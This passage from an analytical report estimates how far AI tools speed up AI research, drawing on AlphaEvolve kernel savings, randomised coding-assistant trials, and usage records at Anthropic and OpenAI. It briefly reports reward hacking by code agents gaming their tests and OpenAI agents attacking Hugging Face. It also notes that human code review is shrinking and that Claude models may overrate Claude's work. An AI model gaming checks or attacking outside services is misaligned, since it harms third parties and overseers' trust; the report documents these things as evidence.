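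Hidden tests give further protection. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies thousands of attempts by three frontier models and checks the agents' programs on a separate, hidden set of tasks. Google's held-out matrix shapes serve a similar purpose. Engineers can also limit what the search may change. The tile rule affects only how the chip divides up a multiplication, and the Borg formula only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad version of either would waste time but not produce wrong answers.

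Tests on sample inputs cannot prove that a program is always right. For the FlashAttention code, Google's researchers checked every proposed edit on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. A company with thousands of new kernels may not have enough expert time to confirm each one this way.

### Chip design and cooling

Hardware improvements take longer to arrive because a company must finish the design, manufacture the chips and install them. Novikov and colleagues note that designing a chip often takes years. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that a later, more surprising circuit design had also gone into the next TPU generation, but gave no figure for the power or chip area saved.

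Google's earlier work on chip layout led to a long dispute. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a reinforcement learning system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange a chip's large components in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested a version of the method in 2023 and found that older search methods and commercial software often did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued that the original paper left out information needed to check its claims.

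Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the critics had not first trained the method on earlier chips and had used much less compute. They added that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs. This is good evidence that the layouts were fit for manufacture, but it does not settle whether the best rival method would have done better on the same chips. Outsiders cannot test this because Google's TPU designs are not public.

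More efficient cooling is another indirect saving. DeepMind reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40 per cent. If cooling takes a tenth of a centre's electricity, that lowers the total by up to 4 per cent. The chips run no faster, so researchers can run more experiments only if the company uses the saved power or money for more chips.

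### What the saving would have been without AI

These reports establish that particular savings happened, most convincingly where a company measured them after deployment, but they give much less evidence of how often the method works. Novikov and colleagues report a success rate for mathematics, where AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in about 20 per cent of more than 50 problems and matched it in about 75 per cent. They describe four successful projects on Google's own infrastructure but do not say how many others failed. Google also has a commercial reason to publicise successes, since it offers AlphaEvolve to other businesses through Google Cloud. Researchers can count failures as well as successes in controlled tests where agents try to speed up training code, such as the NanoGPT speedrun or Anthropic's own test.

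Engineers might also have found the same improvement themselves. Google's standard design software independently caught the unnecessary bits in the TPU circuit, so AlphaEvolve's edit probably saved little or nothing. If engineers would have found the new tile rule six months later, AlphaEvolve's contribution is six months of 1 per cent savings plus the time they would have spent finding it. AI more likely made a real contribution at Meta, because many of the kernels would not have been worth weeks of manual work.

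Estimates of the engineers' time saved are rough. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve reduced the work on the Gemini kernel from several months to days, while Google DeepMind's announcement, published the same week, says from weeks to days. Neither figure clearly includes the time people spent preparing the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions. Kernels are probably easier to set up, because the goals of speed and correct output are obvious, but someone still has to write a test that the search cannot exploit.

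### Turning saved compute into experiments

If a faster kernel shortens every trial run by 1 per cent, the same chips can do about 1 per cent more runs. With compute weighted at two thirds and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research effort rises by about 0.7 per cent. If hiring and chip purchases triple research effort every year, they add that much in about two days.

However, savings from different kernels add up. Ten separate reductions of 1 per cent would raise research effort by about 7 per cent, roughly as much as doubling everyone's coding speed did in the earlier example. If a laboratory got Meta's 25 per cent increase in training throughput on all its experiments, research effort would rise by 16 per cent, equal to about seven weeks of growth. No frontier laboratory has reported a gain of that size across its research.

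The laboratory also needs people who can use the extra compute. In the earlier examples, the coding assistant raised labour 1.25-fold and the faster kernel raised compute 1.11-fold. If labour and compute were perfect complements and neither was in surplus, either tool alone would leave research effort unchanged. Together they would raise it 1.11-fold, because the researchers would have the time to design more experiments and the compute to run them.

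## Randomised trials of coding assistance

Case reports cannot show what engineers would have achieved without AI. Comparing programmers who use a coding assistant with those who don't can also mislead, because the users may have been faster to begin with or may use the assistant mainly for tasks that suit it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which programmers can use AI, or which tasks they can use it for. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, and researchers can calculate how large a gap in results chance alone is likely to produce.

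### Randomising people or tasks

When researchers randomise people, some participants have the tool for all their work and the others go without. This design measures the effect of daily use, including any skill people gain as they use the tool. But programmers differ so much in speed and in the work they do that a trial may need thousands of them to detect a moderate effect.

When researchers randomise tasks, each participant does some tasks with AI and some without. Differences in participants' general speed then cancel out, so the trial can be much smaller than one that randomises people. However, participants often propose the tasks themselves and can hold back the ones they would hate to do without AI. They may also learn something from the AI on one task that helps them on a later task without it, which makes the measured effect smaller.

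### Copilot on one small task

GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants, originally suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested it in May and June 2022, just before its general release. They hired 95 freelancers to write a small web server in JavaScript that had to pass 12 automatic tests, and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed.

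Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the group without it took 161. The Copilot group therefore took 56 per cent less time (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 89 per cent), a task speed-up of 2.3. The four slowest people were all in the group without Copilot, but leaving them out did not change the conclusion. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more.

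The researchers came mostly from Microsoft and GitHub, which sell Copilot, and they did not measure the quality of the code. The task, writing a basic web server, was also unusually favourable to AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that it is unlike most programming work and probably resembles much of the code in the model's training data. They cite a later company trial by Paradis and colleagues, also on a set task, in which the gain was only 21 per cent. At ANZ Bank, programmers with Copilot were on average 42 per cent more productive on programming tasks, according to *Dear Diary* (2024).

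### Field trials at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, 2025) analysed trials of Copilot in developers' ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt the tool. Microsoft randomised 1,746 developers, some individually and some by team, and Accenture randomised 320 individually. The manufacturer gave all 3,054 of its developers access, but randomised when each team received it. After exclusions, the combined analysis covered 4,867 developers.

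The outcome measured was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review. Many developers submit none in a given week. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.9 a week before the trial, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so even a trial of this size produced imprecise results.

Only 8.5 per cent of the developers offered Copilot at Microsoft signed up within two weeks, and two reminders five months later raised the figure to 42.5 per cent. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who adopted the tool because they were offered it. For example, if an offer raises a group's average output by 10 per cent and two in five accept, the gain per user is 25 per cent.

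By this method, Copilot users completed 26 per cent more pull requests (standard error 10.3 points, 95 per cent interval roughly 6 to 46 per cent). The company estimates were 27 per cent at Microsoft, 18 per cent at Accenture and 54 per cent at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture had abandoned a second trial after layoffs affected 42 per cent of the participants. That trial's estimate was negative but very imprecise, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21 per cent.

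Becker and colleagues object that an assistant can raise the number of pull requests without raising productivity, for instance if people split the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues reply that a company's own conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the changes, while at Accenture the proportion of builds that compiled without errors fell by 17 per cent.

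### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR avoided the counting problem by setting the tasks in advance and measuring how long each one took. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls their study the first independent randomised trial among those it covers.

The 16 participants maintained open-source projects with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on these projects for five years on average and received $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each item would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that item. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

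The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' earlier time estimates. The developers reported their own hours, including time spent revising code after others had reviewed it.

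The researchers labelled a sample of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more often.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI actually took 119 with it, but they thought it had taken 80. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39 per cent saving and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

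The developers were wrong about the difference that AI made, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match.

People can also underestimate the gain. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial guessed that the tool saved 35 per cent of the time, while the measured saving was 56 per cent. The group without Copilot, who had only seen a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average answer as the group that had used it. In METR's trial, participants' average estimate changed by only four percentage points between the first forecast and the end. In both trials, people seem to have reported their general opinion of the tool, which using it had hardly changed.

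Nobody has established what caused the gap between developers' perceived and measured speed. In Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush of METR says that the trial does not fully explain it. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, compared AI to a button with a 1 per cent chance of fixing everything, which people keep pressing because the alternative is tedious. Whatever the cause, surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them should be checked against measured comparisons.

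### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other ten. One of the five is overconfidence. Developers who think a tool is helping will keep using it when it isn't.

Two others concern the developers' knowledge of their projects. The slowdown was greater on tasks where they rated themselves as experts, and smaller where they needed to look things up. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code changes, thought AI had saved him three hours. Long-standing maintainers also know things that nobody has written down, such as which odd-looking line must stay because older software depends on it. The AI did not have this information and sometimes made edits in the wrong place.

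The remaining two factors are the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, and all reported having to change AI-written code. They spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any single factor.

Critics have focused on the developers' limited experience with Cursor. Only seven of the 16 (44 per cent) had used it before, although nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those seven were slowed by about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is some evidence against the objection, but seven is a small group, and Becker and colleagues accept that much longer practice might have produced a gain.

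Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more than the task required. They wrote 47 per cent more code per hour of forecast work on tasks where AI was allowed. But the developers who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed less than the others, and one would expect them to have been slowed more if extra work had caused the delay.

The tools have changed a great deal since then. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the agent in METR's trial had limited capabilities and that developers worked with it interactively instead of leaving it to finish a task alone. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without help, though it typically left out required tests or documentation. They expected more reliable models to speed up the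 same developers, so the trial is best read as measuring early-2025 tools on work that suited them badly.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

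| Trial | Tools | Participants | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers | 26% more pull requests | About 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
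| METR, returning developers | Late-2025 tools | 10 open-source developers | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new developers | Late-2025 tools | 47 open-source developers | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers these new estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, probably in part because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

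A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that benefit from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the other six. AI saves four of the 20 hours, or 20 per cent. If she keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial covers 14 hours of work and the measured saving is one hour, or 7 per cent.

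Developers also left unfinished some tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of these. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI will be too short. METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the speedup, but adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

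An outside analysis fits this account. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across the whole sample and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the kind of task they were likely to withhold. TFD also estimated a 25 per cent speed-up for the developer who gained most, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck.

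METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as suggesting "material acceleration". The longer post is more cautious. It says the speed-up was likely larger in early 2026 than in early 2025, a judgement based partly on conversations with participants, but describes the trial data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

Even the more favourable estimate implies only a small effect on a whole research programme. If coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's week, saving 18 per cent of that time raises their productivity by about 8 per cent. With labour weighted at one third and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research effort rises by about 2.5 per cent. The 56 per cent saving from the 2022 trial would raise it by about 9 per cent, and the slowdown found in early 2025 would lower it by about 2 per cent.

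### Other designs for testing agents

One way to prevent developers from withholding tasks is to have someone else choose them. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a case study at a company, had two groups of developers work on assigned robotics tasks for two days. On the first day, one group had an AI agent in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the researchers could compare the same people with and without it. The team lead also set a time limit for each task. Time limits keep the day on schedule, but they obscure part of any difference in speed, because a task that needed one more hour counts the same as one that needed five.

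*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compares 62 developers who used AI with 14 who did not, on tasks with a 25-minute limit. The AI users completed more of every subtask, and all ten people who solved everything were among them. That last result is weak evidence that AI helped, because with groups this unequal, all ten would fall in the AI group about 11 per cent of the time even if AI made no difference.

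Better agents also raise the question of how much the person still contributes. *CentaurEval* (2025) describes a controlled study with people working alone, Copilot's agent working alone, and the two working together. A trial that only compares people with and without AI cannot show whether the agent would have done as well unsupervised, which a laboratory needs to know when deciding how closely to check its agents.

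### Tools for building models

All of these trials concern general programming. *Nailing Prediction*, by Bojinov, Yue and Hamilton, tested tools for machine learning directly, by removing access to them. The tools were ordinary software libraries with ready-made code for training many kinds of model, not AI assistants.

The experiment was a 48-hour contest for teams of one or two people, mostly students at American universities. The teams received data on water pumps in Tanzania, such as location, age and management, and had to predict which pumps worked. Of the 122 teams that started, a random half could use any software library. The others could use only libraries for simple statistical models, but could program more advanced methods themselves.

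Bojinov and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale from a simple baseline at 0 to the best entry at 1. Losing the libraries lowered teams' scores by about 30 per cent of that range. The researchers then retrained the winning models on less and less data, and found that cutting the training data to 10–15 per cent of its original size caused the same loss in quality. By that comparison, having the libraries was equivalent to having seven to ten times as much data. As with the coding assistants, participants expected the effect to be larger than it was.

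The libraries replaced some skills and made others more valuable. The best restricted team focused on preparing informative variables from the raw data, whereas the best unrestricted team tried several advanced models and kept the most accurate. Teams with broad data science experience lost less without the libraries, and teams that knew the libraries well gained more from them. A new tool may therefore help little until researchers have learned to use it.

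This is good evidence that tools can affect a model's quality as well as the time spent building it. However, the size of the effect is a poor guide to frontier research. Only 68 of the 122 teams submitted a score, and the data set was small. Two days also gave the restricted teams little time to write their own replacements, whereas a laboratory that lost a library would rebuild it.

### Research code, parallel agents and slow effects

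None of these trials measured work on the private training code of a frontier laboratory. Such code is probably large and familiar to its maintainers, like the code in METR's first trial. But researchers also write many short programs for a single analysis, often with unfamiliar methods, and Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with substantial gains on small new projects. Whether a laboratory gains much could depend on how much of its work is of each kind. A laboratory can also train an assistant on its own code, which the open-source developers could not do.

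Measuring time per task can also understate the time saved when people run several agents at once. Suppose three tasks would each take 90 minutes by hand. A developer starts an agent on each, supervises all three, and finishes everything in an hour. If she records an hour for each task, the trial shows a saving of a third, but she has done four and a half hours of work in one, a saving of 78 per cent. Some participants in METR's second trial had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

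Effects that build up over months are even harder to detect. People may get better at using AI, or careless use may leave code that is hard to maintain. Cui and colleagues found hints that Copilot's benefit grew with experience, but their randomised comparison was not precise enough to confirm it. Microsoft's trial was the longest, at about eight months, and ended early because developers in the comparison group had heard of AI assistants and wanted access. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. These would give a cleaner estimate of the immediate speed-up but could not detect the slower effects.

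## Usage records from software firms and AI laboratories

Companies record every change to their code and, increasingly, how much their staff use AI. These records can cover hundreds or thousands of people for years, so they can reveal slow effects that a short trial would miss. But without random assignment, it is harder to tell what effect AI had.

### A company that set out to double its output

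In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools with no spending limit. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

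The whole increase cannot be attributed to AI, because other things at the company changed over the same months. Comparing users with non-users would also be misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive before they had the tools. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If a developer's output rises by 30 per cent and her colleagues' by 10 per cent, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18.

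The main estimate is a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept rising with further use. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. However, that growth is only a correlation, and developers who were getting more done for other reasons may have used more AI.

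The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But AI-written code can be wordier, so larger pull requests do not prove that each one achieved more. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers on large, long-established projects. He and colleagues could not tell how much of the growth came from practice and how much from better models. When they added a fake model release to their analysis, in a month without a real one, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

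### Who reads the code

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company handled the extra reviews mainly with AI, which reviewed 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, up from about 19 per cent. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

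Changes written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same developers, but the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is some reassurance about quality, though this measure would not detect code that works but is hard to maintain later.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found that human review tended to decline as signs of AI use increased. By the end of the study, 17 per cent of pull requests showed signs of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because developers can use AI without leaving signs of it.

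### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect at successive stages of software production. It used public records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and usage data from GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Developers save related lines of code together as a commit, and one or more commits make up a pull request. A merged pull request is still only part of a product, and from time to time developers package a whole project as a numbered release for others to use.

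The next table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
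| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to 140 per cent, and the second kind brought it to 180 per cent.

The gain shrinks because people still do much of the work at the later stages, such as reading pull requests, testing whether the new parts work together, and deciding whether the project is ready for release. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a CES combination of the previous stage's output and new human effort. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 fits their estimates best, so additional code is a poor substitute for the human effort that follows it. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code gives 1.24 times the output at the next stage, and unlimited code would give only 1.26 times the output. That limit would rise if AI could also do the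 reviewing and testing.

To estimate the causal effect of AI tools, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison, because many of them may have used AI privately. As checks, the researchers applied their method to coding tools without AI and compared their autocomplete result with the company trials that Cui and colleagues analysed. However, a developer may take up an agent because she is about to start a large project, in which case the estimated effect would include some work she had already planned. Each release also counts once, however much it contains, so the 30 per cent figure could be too low as a measure of finished work.

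Demand can also limit the gain. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a broad increase since mid-2025. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The additional applications may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them. AI laboratories do not need customers for their research code, but the supply of chips for experiments can still limit their gain.

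Suppose AI raised the productivity of a laboratory's researchers by 30 to 46 per cent, from the increase in releases to He and colleagues' main estimate. With labour weighted at one third and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, research effort would rise by 9 to 13 per cent. A laboratory that triples its research effort every year achieves the same increase in four to six weeks.

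### Anthropic's code

AI laboratories have published similar records about their own staff, but without a comparison group. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into the company's code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure may be too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line Claude wrote and the lines not attributed to Claude include code generated by ordinary software.

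Engineers were by then merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so if Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times as much as they merged before. Claude's share of the code therefore does not mean that it has taken over four fifths of the work engineers used to do.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and Kwa's adjustments for longer and less important code reduced it to about twofold. Some of the additional code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would be very unlikely to assign an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes are worth what the company gains from fewer errors, which could be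 far less than four years' salary.

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it is merged. In the company's test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai failures.

### Research work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to the news site Infobae (2026), Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

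The index covers more of a researcher's work than a count of code does, but Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own Claude models for the ratings. A Claude model may rate another Claude's work too highly, and averaging many ratings would not remove a bias they all share. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's scores.

Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it would imply a limited speed-up. If it corresponds to 26 per cent of researchers' former working time, and Claude now does all of that work, Amdahl's law implies that productivity rises by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The time researchers spend supervising Claude reduces this gain. Claude may also speed up tasks that it does not lead, which the index would leave out.

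### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has given two accounts of how its research staff use coding agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reports that by mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked, but the figure measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it adds up the hours of all the agents running at once, including those started by other agents, for a total of 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. An agent that spends eight hours on a wrong idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug.

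By the November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, the median had reached $2,400 a day, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than its list price, but the chips that run the agents could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. Staff said in a survey that they would give up a good deal of compute to keep the agents, but this is their opinion of the agents' value, not a measurement.

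The November update also estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work.

| Task | Success without help | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
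| Answering technical questions | 72% | iXBT |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | iXBT |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% | OpenAI |

The figure for serving code is low even though Google and Meta reported gains from AI-written kernels. Kernels are easier to test automatically than much of the other code that serves a model, and a change to that other code may have to work with many other parts of the system.

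### Choosing what to delegate

OpenAI warns that part of the rise from 23 to 46 per cent may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if agents succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of serving-code tasks, and monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 30 per cent. If researchers delegate more monitoring, until it makes up four tenths, the rate rises to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents.

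Some evidence suggests such a shift. OpenAI reported in September that the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of task at the top of the table, grew notably between January and August. But researchers may also have delegated harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Tests that give every model the same tasks avoid this problem, though they may resemble daily work less closely.

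According to the September account, OpenAI measured success up to July by having an AI system judge each result and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome, so if agents fail more often in those cases, the published success rates are too high. During the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

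The time an agent saves depends on its success rate and on how long it takes to instruct it and check its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, instructing and checking take half an hour, and she does the task herself whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23 per cent, she needs 2.8 hours on average, barely less than working alone. At 46 per cent she needs 2.1 hours, a task speed-up of 1.4. If instructing and checking take a full hour, she is slower than working alone at the lower success rate and only about 15 per cent faster at the higher one.

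### Code, agent-hours and experiments as measures of research

Agent-hours and spending are the weakest evidence of research output, because they measure inputs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. By April 2026, spending averaged $856 per developer per month, about a third of what OpenAI's median researcher used in a day six months later. If extra use adds similarly little output at OpenAI, a fourfold rise in spending could produce only a modest rise in output.

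The volume of code is closer to a result, but Demirer and colleagues' figures show that it can differ widely from the amount of finished work. OpenAI has also reported that code per active contributor rose several-fold from its pre-2025 level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Without figures on what the code was for, this is weak evidence of faster research.

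The number of experiments is a more informative measure, because laboratories need experiments to find out which ideas work. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company points out that its compute also grew greatly over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The average covers only people who ran experiments, and a ten-minute test counts the same as a run that occupies thousands of chips.

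OpenAI also held back some of its most important work in August. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In the week after 7 August, it also cut the computing power for training runs on its strongest class of models by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly moved about 85 per cent of the freed capacity to other models. The number of experiments can therefore reach a record while the laboratory delays the ones that matter most to its next model.

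A better record would count the changes that still helped in larger runs and went into a final model, and the compute spent to find each one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such figures. OpenAI does report one modest sign of time saved. Its researchers now post fewer questions in an internal channel for technical help from other teams, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. One team has stopped holding its help sessions. Agents probably answer many of those questions now, which saves time for both the person who asks and the colleague who used to reply. High-level planning, however, is still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write.

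## What AI researchers say about their own speed-up

Usage records measure code, agent-hours and experiments, but not how much of the work was worth doing. Researchers can judge that better, and several organisations have asked them. Typical answers from 2026 range from a gain of 40 per cent to a twelvefold one, partly because the organisations asked the question differently.

### Two sets of interviews from 2024

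Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, non-profit organisations and universities for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All eight expected AI to help most with engineering (writing and debugging code) over the next five years. They said choosing a hypothesis is vital but fairly quick, while the coding needed to test it is slow, even for senior people.

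The participants disagreed about how much AI would speed up their work. Two expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect on research, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four expected something in between.

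Owen also showed them sample tasks from tests then under development. In one, an AI system had to change how a model relates its input tokens to one another, then retrain and test the model. In another, it had to find a timing error in code for Nvidia chips. Six of the eight thought a system that could do such tasks alone would automate a substantial share of their working hours. Estimates ranged from 60 per cent of one person's time to "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six also doubted that AI would reach that level soon.

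The obstacles they named were reliability, open-ended planning, using long inputs, deep reasoning and novelty. One researcher explained that reliability matters so much in research because, if an agent tries a new network design and reports failure, the researcher cannot tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a hypothetical company in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies the labour by 900. In this scenario, compute for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company has enough extra chips to run the copies.

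The five researchers guessed that AI progress would then be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. The worked examples give a similar answer. Multiplying labour by 900 raises research effort about 9.7-fold if labour is weighted at one third and the elasticity of substitution is 1. If methods then improve 9.7 times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, overall progress is at first between four and five times as fast.

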